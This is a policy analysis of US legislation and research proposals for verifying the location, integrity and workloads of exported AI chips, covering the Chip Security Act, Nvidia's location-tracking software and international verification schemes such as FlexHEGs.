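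### The June 2026 amendment as a research charter

The 2025 texts put the requirement first and the study later. Huizenga reversed that order in June when he adapted the bill for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Under the June text, Commerce would first conduct a study and report to Congress within 210 days. The requirement would then apply "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in that report. If Commerce recommended nothing beyond inspections, it would not have to require anything more.

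The amendment adds research provisions that were not in the 2025 versions. The first report must identify research and development directions that could make the mechanisms more robust, and incentives to promote that work. Later reports must do the same, and Commerce would support research where this would speed up the development of better mechanisms.

These clauses and the assessment's questions are the closest Congress has come to writing a charter for research on chip verification. A DARPA program manager could use much of the assessment as an initial list of research questions, since IFP and CNAS wanted a research program to answer nearly the same ones.

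But Commerce would have to answer them without new money. Its existing semiconductor research funds are large enough to cover a program of the size IFP suggested, but the amendment doesn't tell Commerce to use them, and officials would have to take the money from other projects.

The amendment assigns the duty to the Secretary of Commerce rather than to a research agency. The Secretary could give it to NIST, to BIS or to a team drawn from both. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would advise, but the amendment does not assign them projects to run in their laboratories or through DARPA. It mentions federally funded research centers only as parties to consult. The only task assigned to the Defense Secretary alone is a yearly report on how China's Rocket Force, the military branch that controls most of the country's missiles, uses AI.

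The official purpose of the May 2025 bills was for Commerce "to issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, but the bills set out no process for writing standards. Neither they nor the June amendment mentions NIST, though this sounds like work for NIST.

The amendment also does not call for a prototype. Commerce could meet every deadline by consulting companies, collecting estimates and publishing reports. The amendment does not provide for competing teams, a technical target such as a key that survives three months of professional attack, or a point at which a failing design loses its funding. The secretary could choose to add all of these with or without the amendment.

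The timetable would also make it hard to use the results. If the president signed the text on December 31, 2026, the latest dates would be:

- **July 29, 2027:** first report, including directions for research;
- **September 27, 2027:** proposed rule;
- **December 31, 2027:** final rule and first requirement;
- **December 31, 2028:** first assessment of improved mechanisms, repeated each year until the end of 2031;
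- **December 31, 2030:** last date for requiring improvements from the first assessment.

Seven months is enough time to survey existing technology but not to do much laboratory work. If Commerce began funding research only with the 2028 assessment, and research took two years and design and manufacturing two more, as in the earlier example, the first chips would go on sale at the end of 2032. The period for acting on the first assessment would have ended two years before. Later assessments would open new periods, the last ending in December 2033, so Commerce could still require the feature, but with only about a year to spare. Starting research after the first report, in the summer of 2027, would put the chips on sale roughly 17 months earlier.

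Some of Huizenga's other changes make a requirement for new hardware less likely. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require any form of location verification that needs physical changes to a chip. It covers only products designed or marketed for data centers, which excludes consumer graphics cards. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the 2025 drafts.

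Huizenga weakened the committee's reporting requirement. The committee's text said that the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks, while his June 2026 text says it "may include" one. But his text would also let Commerce demand details for the register of chips from almost anyone in the supply chain, including designers, distributors and the firms that guard the chips. The 2025 version would have required them only from companies with export licenses or similar permission. The wider access would help investigators deal with the scattered resellers who often handle a chip after its first sale. It would also provide a good estimate of how many chips go missing and where, which a research program currently lacks.

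### Into the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Attaching the act to the defense bill was attractive because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, while most bills that win a committee vote go no further.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version early on June 5, 2026 (Washington Examiner, *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate*, 2026). Huizenga filed his amendment on June 28 with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the full House may consider. Filing is only a request, and hundreds of filed amendments never get a vote.

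By mid-July the act was part of a larger effort to put three export-control measures into the bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The other two had come through the same House committee:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would have the government review exports of high-end AI chips with military uses and would restrict adversaries' access to them. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, introduced it in December 2025, and the committee approved it the next month, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026).
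- The **MATCH Act** would limit China's access to the machines and parts needed to make advanced chips. The committee approved it in April, as described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

The first deals with which chips American companies may sell, and the second with what China can make for itself. Only the Chip Security Act deals with what happens to a chip after a lawful sale. The measures also affect one another, since a tighter ban raises the price that Chinese buyers will pay a smuggler, which increases the need for checks.

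The full House had passed its defense bill by mid-October, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. They can add bills from other committees at this stage, but usually only if the chairs of those committees consent. This gave Tim Scott of South Carolina a great deal of influence in the Senate. He chaired the Banking Committee, which handles export controls and had received Cotton's bill in May 2025.

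In November, scrutiny of Nvidia led many Republicans to join Democrats in calling for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. That month, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Foster the act's tracking requirements were technically doable, though industry opposed the bill. Two House committees interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang on December 1, and he was due before Scott's committee on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

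On December 3, Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement." According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the three bills to the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval. Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that leaders might release the full package within days.

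The AI Overwatch Act in that package would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. The ban would make location evidence more useful for the newer chips. An H200 in Shanghai may be there legally, but finding a newly exported Blackwell chip there would by itself be strong evidence of a violation.

### What was law on December 5, 2026

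By that date, no version of the Chip Security Act had become law, and neither had the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Negotiators do not appear to have published the defense bill's final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it before the president could sign it.

No federal statute required exported AI chips to carry location verification, and none ordered Commerce to assess stronger mechanisms or support research on them. Commerce could already have done much of this on its own, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it attach conditions to export licenses. Commerce's November rule on remote access shows how quickly it can impose new duties.

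Given the agreement among congressional leaders, some version of the act will probably pass, but a one-line description such as "includes the Chip Security Act" does not show which one. Cotton's bill gave Commerce 180 days, while Huizenga's amendment gave it a year. Only Huizenga's amendment has the research clauses, which are easy to cut because no agency or company would lose money.

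## Whether the technology already exists or still needs research

The Chip Security Act would let Commerce require only techniques that are already feasible, so the case for a separate research program depends on whether those techniques can do everything export officials need. Locating a cooperative owner's chip is much easier than protecting the chip's key from a hostile owner or proving what the chip has computed, but both sides have often argued as if "the technology" were one thing.

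### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the association and other trade groups had written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025, asking for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation.

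The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that defended the bill, replied that the trade groups had set an impossible condition. They wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect but opposed the deployment that would validate it. The objection is fair, but a trial on a few thousand chips in several countries would supply much of the evidence without global deployment.

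In November 2026, Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a very different account of the industry's view. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the tracking measures. Foster described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Foster also said the representatives "never put anything in writing."

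This is weak evidence on its own because it is a supporter's memory of private conversations. But the Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop." It is also unclear what "this" meant in the reported remark. The bill would accept inspections, company certificates or pings, and the first two are plainly feasible. Even for pings, a system that usually identifies the right country is much easier to build than one that a foreign intelligence service cannot fool.

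Other supporters said early on that the technology existed. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security purposes. But Google's task is unusually easy because it owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network, and has no reason to evade its own tracking. Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology also backed the bill in a letter quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. Their support is weak evidence of feasibility, because a tracking requirement could bring them business.

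### What Nvidia has built

By December 2025 Nvidia had a working system for locating its chips. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and planned to offer it as an optional software update. The system uses the chips' "confidential computing" features, which hide a customer's data from whoever operates the machine and let the chip sign reports about itself. It is a version of the ping method that uses Nvidia's own servers as landmarks. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says its accuracy is comparable to that of other internet-based services.

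Nvidia announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that month. Besides location, it monitors power use, memory, errors and configuration, and it has no kill switch, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. A data-center operator might install it just to find failing machines. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, has an open-source version, and uses cryptography to check that a GPU is running as it should.

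On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neocloud" providers outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs, must use the tool. Nvidia said in its press release that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company had apparently begun to pressure providers earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to become official partners.

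The requirement is strong evidence that location tracking is feasible for cooperative customers, but weaker evidence that it would work against smugglers. A company that buys servers for its own use is not a neocloud, and a shell company set up to divert chips has no reason to seek partner status. Nvidia will continue to check equipment at customers' sites after delivery, which is sensible because software cannot report on a machine that nobody has switched on.

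Older chips are another gap. Nvidia reportedly planned to introduce location checks on its Blackwell generation first. An Nvidia official said the company was examining options for the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). These earlier generations include many of the chips that export officials have worried about for years, such as the Hopper H100 and H200.

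Nvidia does not appear to have published an error rate for Fleet Intelligence or the results of any outside test. It could probably calculate the false alarm rate cheaply, since its staff visit some customers' sites and it could count how often the software puts a chip in the wrong country when an inspector has just seen it in the right one. Measuring how many diverted chips the software would miss would require someone to try to fool it.

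### What public tests have measured

There have been few public tests of location checks on AI chips. Researchers have demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100 with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary." Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks, so an operator might not need to build a dedicated network. Neither account gives the number of chips tested or the method's accuracy, so the demonstration shows little beyond the fact that the parts work together.

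Better evidence on accuracy comes from outside the field. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a service that locates internet addresses from message delays, even when some participants lie about their measurements. In the baseline test, the service located addresses to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area. That would be accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. The test did not involve AI chips or keys that an owner might try to extract.

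The most carefully reported experiment on AI chips tests a chip's identity rather than its location. Tee and Happel wanted to recognize a GPU without relying on a stored key. Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach the counter, so each chip produces a characteristic pattern. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a ping, and this number changes the race.

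The program ran ten times on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs with each of two random numbers, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and number, eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of the two test runs matched it every time.

A perfect score on 24 chips is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 mistakes in a fleet of 100,000. Tee and Happel say the method needs testing on more chips, at different temperatures, and over time to see whether patterns stay the same as chips age. They also want repeated attempts to break the method, which would be easier with Nvidia's private knowledge of its designs. Happel works for TamperSec, a hardware security company, and so has some commercial interest in the subject.

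Speed is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than a ping. Under the timing formula, an uncertainty of only 1% in the running time, or 29 milliseconds, means an uncertainty of 2,900 km in distance, which is more than the distance from Singapore to mainland China. A useful version would have to run much faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to ordinary pings. Avellar and Grunewald cite IAPS estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 each. Ansari, drawing on the same IAPS work, puts setup and maintenance below $1 million over several years. These figures differ by a large factor, but a company of Nvidia's size could easily afford either.

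Estimates of the time needed differ more. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the existing features could be in use in as little as six months, while critics of the bill pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Both could be right, because software can quickly start using a key that is already in the chip but cannot make the silicon around it harder to attack.

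### How the 2026 taxonomy sorts the mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the most systematic attempt to separate what works from what people have only proposed. It reviews policy papers and engineering research from 2022 to 2026 and merges overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor the use of chips, six verify claims about them, and seven enforce limits. Ansari then places each on a four-step scale based on the same readiness levels that US agencies use:

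- **Currently deployable** (levels 7–9): a working prototype or production system exists.
- **Near-term** (levels 4–6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D** (levels 2–3): the idea is plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative** (level 1): there is a concept but no clear way to build it.

A mechanism can receive two ratings if its easy and hard versions differ. The table applies the scale to the tasks that matter most for a research program. Ansari does not rate tamper evidence separately, so the tamper evidence row uses the ratings for the closest mechanisms.

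| Task | Easier version and rating | Harder version and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rough location | Timing checks in software: near-term | Checks built into tamper-resistant hardware: requires R&D |
| Protection of keys | Signed reports using today's commercial features: near-term | Signed reports that stay reliable against a state holding the chip: requires R&D |
| Tamper evidence | Physical inspection: currently deployable | An enclosure that detects intrusion and wipes its secrets: requires R&D |
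| Workloads | Cloud records and classifiers, with a cooperative provider: currently deployable | Secure operation counts and proof of training: requires R&D |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari did not poll experts or test hardware, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Secret work by companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than published work. At least one rating already looks too low. Fleet Intelligence is a production system, so rough location checks for willing customers now fit the definition of "currently deployable."

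Avellar and Grunewald use different categories and are more optimistic about pings. They rate the method "novel" because no export regulator uses it yet, but they rate its effectiveness "high," which they define as difficult to evade even for well-funded groups linked to a state. That rating is hard to reconcile with their own statement that determined owners can evade the method, or with Ansari's view that tamper-resistant versions need research. Their ratings, too, are based on judgment, not tests. It is safer to assume that pings would catch careless smugglers and make evasion harder for skilled ones.

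Ansari advises legislators to fund research on immature mechanisms and not to legislate "the outcome prematurely." This advice applies more to the operating-license bill that Foster now plans to introduce in 2027 than to the Chip Security Act's first requirement. A Reuters story reposted by SemiWiki described blocking unlicensed chips from starting as more complex than verifying their location. Ansari likewise rates hardware off-switches as needing R&D. Nvidia's reported assurances about tracking don't show whether it could meet an operating-license requirement.

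### Keeping a key safe from its owner

Nvidia designed its confidential computing features for cloud customers who want to protect their data from other customers and from the cloud company. Tee and Happel, citing a 2025 Nvidia white paper, note that these features are not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Fleet Intelligence relies on the same features, so its reports can be quite trustworthy when they come from an ordinary cloud company but much less so when they come from a state laboratory.

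The protection may not have to be perfect. Ansari argues that even a state would struggle to open and probe thousands of chips individually. In the cost formula for attacks, this keeps c, the cost of repeating an attack on each chip, high however many chips the attacker has. If a smuggler could make a hypothetical $15,000 on each diverted chip, a design that cost $20,000 per chip to defeat would stop the trade, even though an expert could still break any one chip. A program manager could use a minimum cost per chip as a technical target. Ansari considers a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing more dangerous, because it could affect a whole production run at once.

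Engineers have proposed two broad arrangements. The first, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that the circuits will need more transistors once designers add the defenses that payment cards need against similar attacks. The second puts a single guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure, as in IFP's proposed prototype. Designers can concentrate their effort on one barrier, but a single failure defeats the whole system. Nobody has published measurements of how much this second arrangement would slow the chip.

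A program concerned only with location could be simpler than IFP's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a location check requires only that a device can reliably prove its identity, so it does not need a processor that inspects all the chip's data. Stronger physical protection for the identity key would by itself make location checks much more trustworthy. To reveal less about customers, the same paper suggests that the device could contact a landmark without identifying itself, work out its own location, and sign only the statement that it is in a permitted area.

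### Evidence of tampering

Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of an attack, since hardware that no state can break may be impossible to build. Nuclear inspectors have long taken this approach. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps its surveillance cameras in containers that reveal any attempt to open them.

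An AI chip is harder to seal than a camera because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat, needs very fast connections, and sometimes breaks. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year. A useful seal would have to survive cooling and normal handling, and inspectors would need a way to tell a legitimate repair from an attack.

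Someone also has to inspect the seals. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. A chip that has left the country would probably miss the deadline, and staff could examine those that arrive for signs of tampering. These inspections would need trained staff, secure storage and a register of chips, but no new chip technology. They could start before any research program finished and would become more useful if later chips had better seals.

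### Checking what a chip has computed

Cloud companies can already measure how much computing a customer uses, since they charge for it. Avellar and Grunewald give the calculation:

operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

If the retailer in the earlier example uses its 2,000 rented H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, it performs about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. BIS could compare that total with a limit, but the total, like a location check, would not show whether the retailer had trained a language model or a recommender system.

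Finding out what the chips did requires either the cloud company's cooperation or reliable evidence from the chips themselves. The H100 has counters that record operations and memory use, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking on a hostile owner. Confidential computing could in principle let a chip sign a statement about the program it ran. Training a leading model uses thousands of GPUs, however, and the H100 version that Ansari describes does not support jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia has said it would add this in a later generation.

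In proof of training, a developer would save snapshots of a model during training, and an inspector would rerun selected stretches to confirm that the claimed data and method produce the claimed result. Ansari reports that existing schemes are not provably secure and that no production system can handle the largest training runs. No one has published figures for false alarms even for the simpler method of inferring AI training from electricity use.

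### What companies will supply without a program

Nvidia and its competitors will probably supply rough location checks without federal research money. The software exists and costs little, and customers will accept it if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped get orders approved. The greater risk is that Nvidia will lose interest when Congress does, and requiring the checks in products would address that risk better than a research grant.

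Chipmakers also have good commercial reasons to improve confidential computing, including for jobs that use many GPUs. AI developers want to rent chips without exposing their models to the cloud company, and hospitals and banks want to protect their data. The same work will produce better firmware security and signed reports.

A chip that protects its key from the chip's own buyer is harder to sell, because the buyer would be paying for protection against itself. AI developers who fear theft want some of this protection, but a thief in a guarded data center may have only minutes with a machine, while a smuggler can keep one in a private laboratory for months. Few customers will pay for the additional protection needed against smugglers unless governments reward it with export access.

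Companies have even less reason to pay independent testers to attack their products and to publish the results. A successful attack could embarrass the manufacturer and help its competitors. But unpublished tests do not help NIST write a standard. Public money is therefore easiest to justify for testing laboratories, shared designs for tamper-evident enclosures, and measuring the error rates of location checks.

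Workload verification falls somewhere in between. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to rent chips to a Chinese retailer under the exemption for recommender systems would gain from a credible way to show what the chips are running. But the company has little reason to help pay for one until BIS says what evidence it would accept.

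## Proposals for allied agencies and for research to support international agreements

The Malaysian cloud company has to convince only BIS, and BIS can assume that Nvidia built the chips honestly. Governments that agreed to limit AI development could not make that assumption about each other's chips. China would have to believe reports from Nvidia's chips, the United States would have to believe reports from Huawei's, and either government could order its own companies to help it cheat. Most of the specific problems this raises had received little or no work by early 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) attributes this to how rarely commercial security has to deal with chip designers, factories, cloud companies and customers who all conspire against the person checking.

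### Trusting a device that the other side designed

An American export official worries that a smuggler will extract a chip's private key. A Chinese official would also worry that the American designer had kept a copy of the key, or that the device sent Washington more information than it should. Such suspicions arise easily, as they did when China summoned Nvidia over the H20.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers several ways to standardize a design that everyone trusts. The countries could examine an existing design until both were satisfied, develop a new one together, or use redundant designs. With redundant designs, each country might supply its own small security processor, and a report would count only if both processors signed it. A back door in one would be useless without a back door in the other. But either country could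 block every report by setting its processor not to sign.

Open designs help because engineers from both countries can study them. But a published design shows only what the factory was supposed to make, so the two sides would also have to take finished devices apart. If a factory had altered 2% of them and inspectors dismantled 150 at random, the chance of picking at least one altered device would be 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration, which is itself a research problem.

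The check must also protect secrets. An AI company's code and trained models may be among the most sensitive things a government has, and an inspector who can read them can copy them. Inspectors could instead rerun part of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust, and learn only whether the result matched. Alternatively, they could look at the code just once, recording a chip's power use while confirming that it is doing permitted work. After leaving, they would check only that the power use still fits the pattern.

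### How long the methods would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assess those two ideas, among many others, for a future US–China agreement. The paper is dated November 2024 and was posted online again in June 2025. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating and has physical access to its own chips. They think a good system should make cheating far more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

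The estimates are rough and based on published work and conversations with experts, not on tests. The methods below are all rated "high" for feasibility, so they differ mainly in how long each would take.

| Method | Estimated time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Honest or checkable reports |
| Counting chips during inspections | Under 1 year | Access to data centers |
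| Joint monitoring of data-center entrances and exits | Under 2 years | Shared cameras and guards |
| Matching power use to an approved job | Under 2 years | A temporary look at the code |
| Ping-based location tracking | 2–4 years | Keys that are secure against a state |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | New chips, or physical access to old ones |

Pings are estimated to take two to four years, although Nvidia's customers already use Fleet Intelligence, because the pings would have to hold up against states. Scher and Thiergart consider the ping itself straightforward, but doubt that the keys in existing chips would withstand the most capable states. If governments needed new chips, they would need at least two more years, both to test them and to convince each other that nobody had planted a back door. Counted from the paper's date, the low end of the two-to-four-year estimate was November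 2026, but the estimate assumes that somebody starts the work and pays for it.

Governments can often avoid waiting for research by granting more access. Inspectors with cameras could track chips within a year or so, if countries let them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also expresses hope that many agreements would not need speculative technology. The case for research is therefore strongest if governments want an agreement but will not accept foreign inspectors in their most important data centers.

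Once governments had located the chips, they would have to show that nobody was using them to break the rules, which is harder than proving that somebody was. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting," in which a data center's operators explain how its chips were used until too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and the operator of a data center with 10,000 H100s can account for 95% of a month's work. The other 5% is 360,000 chip-hours. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier for the Chinese retailer, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit. Ten such data centers could break the limit by pooling their unexplained hours, and Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become practical for at least some developers. The limit would also have to fall over time, because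 training methods are improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that they become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is meant to handle rules that change in this way. Like IFP's proposed prototype, it combines a secure processor with a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with declared work, or use encryption to control which other chips it can exchange data with. An international authority could update the rules remotely.

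*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the devices "conceptual." Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version technicians could add to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. They estimate two to five years for building the functions into new AI chips, including the time for those chips to replace much of the existing stock. If work began in January 2027, the add-on version would arrive between 2028 and 2030, and the built-in version between 2029 and 2032.

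The add-on version would be ready sooner because its processor can be much slower than an AI chip. Engineers can therefore keep it simple, which makes it easier to secure and easier for a suspicious government to examine. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, is a modest precedent. But someone has to find the existing chips before fitting anything to them, and a government planning to cheat would hide some. New chips avoid this problem if inspectors can watch the factories that make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced chips.

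### What would need money first

Registers, inspections and cameras can wait until governments want an agreement, because they can be ready fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart list six things that cannot wait:

- FlexHEGs;
- a data center and computing equipment that both sides trust;
- a record of where existing chips are;
- a record of the chip supply chain;
- chips that can run AI models but not train them;
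- security strong enough to stop states from stealing trained models.

The two records are mainly a job for regulators and companies. The other proposals need engineering, and some might fail. A trusted data center could take years of collaboration because any company that supplies its parts might introduce a back door. It may be impossible to make chips that cannot practically be used for training, since a capable state could send the calculations these chips can't do to other chips or approximate them.

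The secure processor and its enclosure are the best first purchase because they would serve location checks, workload checks and export controls, and would be useful even without an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running pilots first, then having world-class teams attack the designs, and manufacturing last. This order saves the scarcest experts for designs that already work. The attackers might come from intelligence agencies or from an international competition run by NIST.

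Philanthropic funders have paid for some of the early work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported FlexHEG research with $4.1 million in 2024, before Longview's call for proposals.

### Proposals to Britain

ARIA, the British research agency that CNAS had suggested as a partner, has also funded work on the idea. It commissioned a three-part study of FlexHEGs, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025). Their part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers the processor, the enclosure and ways to add both to existing machines. ARIA does not appear to have followed this design study with a program to build the device. It also lists a project on privacy-preserving verification of AI safety, by researchers in Birmingham and Germany. However, a later call under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program sought mathematical methods for securing software against cyberattacks, not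 checks on chips.

Tom Milton made the most specific request to the British government in August 2026, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Milton, 2026). Addressing Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, Milton proposed that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, set up a verification team. AISI would first review existing projects and try to hide forbidden work from them, neither of which would require grants. It would then fund outside groups, perhaps jointly with ARIA, and run experiments with companies and other governments.

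Milton suggested that even a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. Milton estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical research into verification for international agreements, and that about 15 engineers worked on it full-time. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops this technology and would probably benefit from the money. The low spending estimate is still plausible, given how small the known grants are.

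Some of Milton's best evidence comes from nuclear arms control. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to learn whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton proposed similar mock inspections in British data centers. The United States and the Soviet Union also tested nuclear verification methods together in their Joint Verification Experiment. A similar joint trial of a chip verification device would let foreign engineers look for flaws before their government had to rely on it.

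The British government does not appear to have answered Milton publicly. Two months before Milton's request, the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), from the science and technology department (DSIT), created a larger program on hardware security, worth £18 million. The program's stated subjects include memory security, and the plan favors CHERI, a British technology that builds protection against common software flaws into the processor. Such protection could make a security processor harder to hack, but it would not show an inspector what an AI chip was doing.

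The same plan contains a £150 million advance market commitment, the kind of promise that CNAS wanted for secure chips. Britain will use it to buy novel, high-performance chips for inference (running trained models), whereas Scher and Thiergart want inference chips that are useless for training. DSIT could in principle add a verification requirement to a later purchase.

### Joint programs

According to Willison (2026), 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They feared that competition would push companies to automate their own research too quickly. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly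 vague, and the request does not specify an agency or a funding amount.

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposed an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The consortium would fund technical teams and arrange access to hardware, since a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. DARPA would build complete prototypes that let companies prove how they use their chips. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science, and could draw on $1.5 billion it had already set aside for a new kind of research organization. IFP did not estimate the cost of the whole plan.

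Its most original element is a contest in which teams sign mock agreements. CAISI, Britain's AISI or a company might each receive a small cluster and promise, for instance, to run models but not train them. A team would win prizes for breaking its promise undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Fist and colleagues accept that no contestants could match a real intelligence service, but the contest would test devices against people trying hard to defeat them.

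They also acknowledge that American involvement might make other governments trust the technology less. They would like other countries to take part in the research, or at least see it, but decided that a quick start mattered more. However, if China first saw the device after the United States had finished it, Chinese engineers would have to examine it from scratch, and any change they demanded could undo some of the time saved.

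For allies, Fist and colleagues recommended joint technical work through an international network of AI institutes. Its ten members include Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Members would also cooperate with countries outside the network that have similar institutes, such as China. The proposal specifies no budget or division of labor. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands belongs only through the European Union. Both would matter for monitoring production, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the most advanced AI chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs.

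Other international discussion has focused more on the idea of chip verification than on funding it. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that verification might include tracking chips so that governments could recall them (openparliament.ca).

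### The talks of autumn 2026

Fist and colleagues wanted the United States to use its planned AI dialogue with China to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. The two governments announced the dialogue in September 2026, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both official statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither quoted passage mentions verification. An incident channel can work without verification because each government decides what to report.

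In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The promise would be very hard to check with hardware, because a chip might prove which program it ran but not whether an officer considered the program's advice before giving an order. Neither meeting appears to have produced a public request for joint research on verification.

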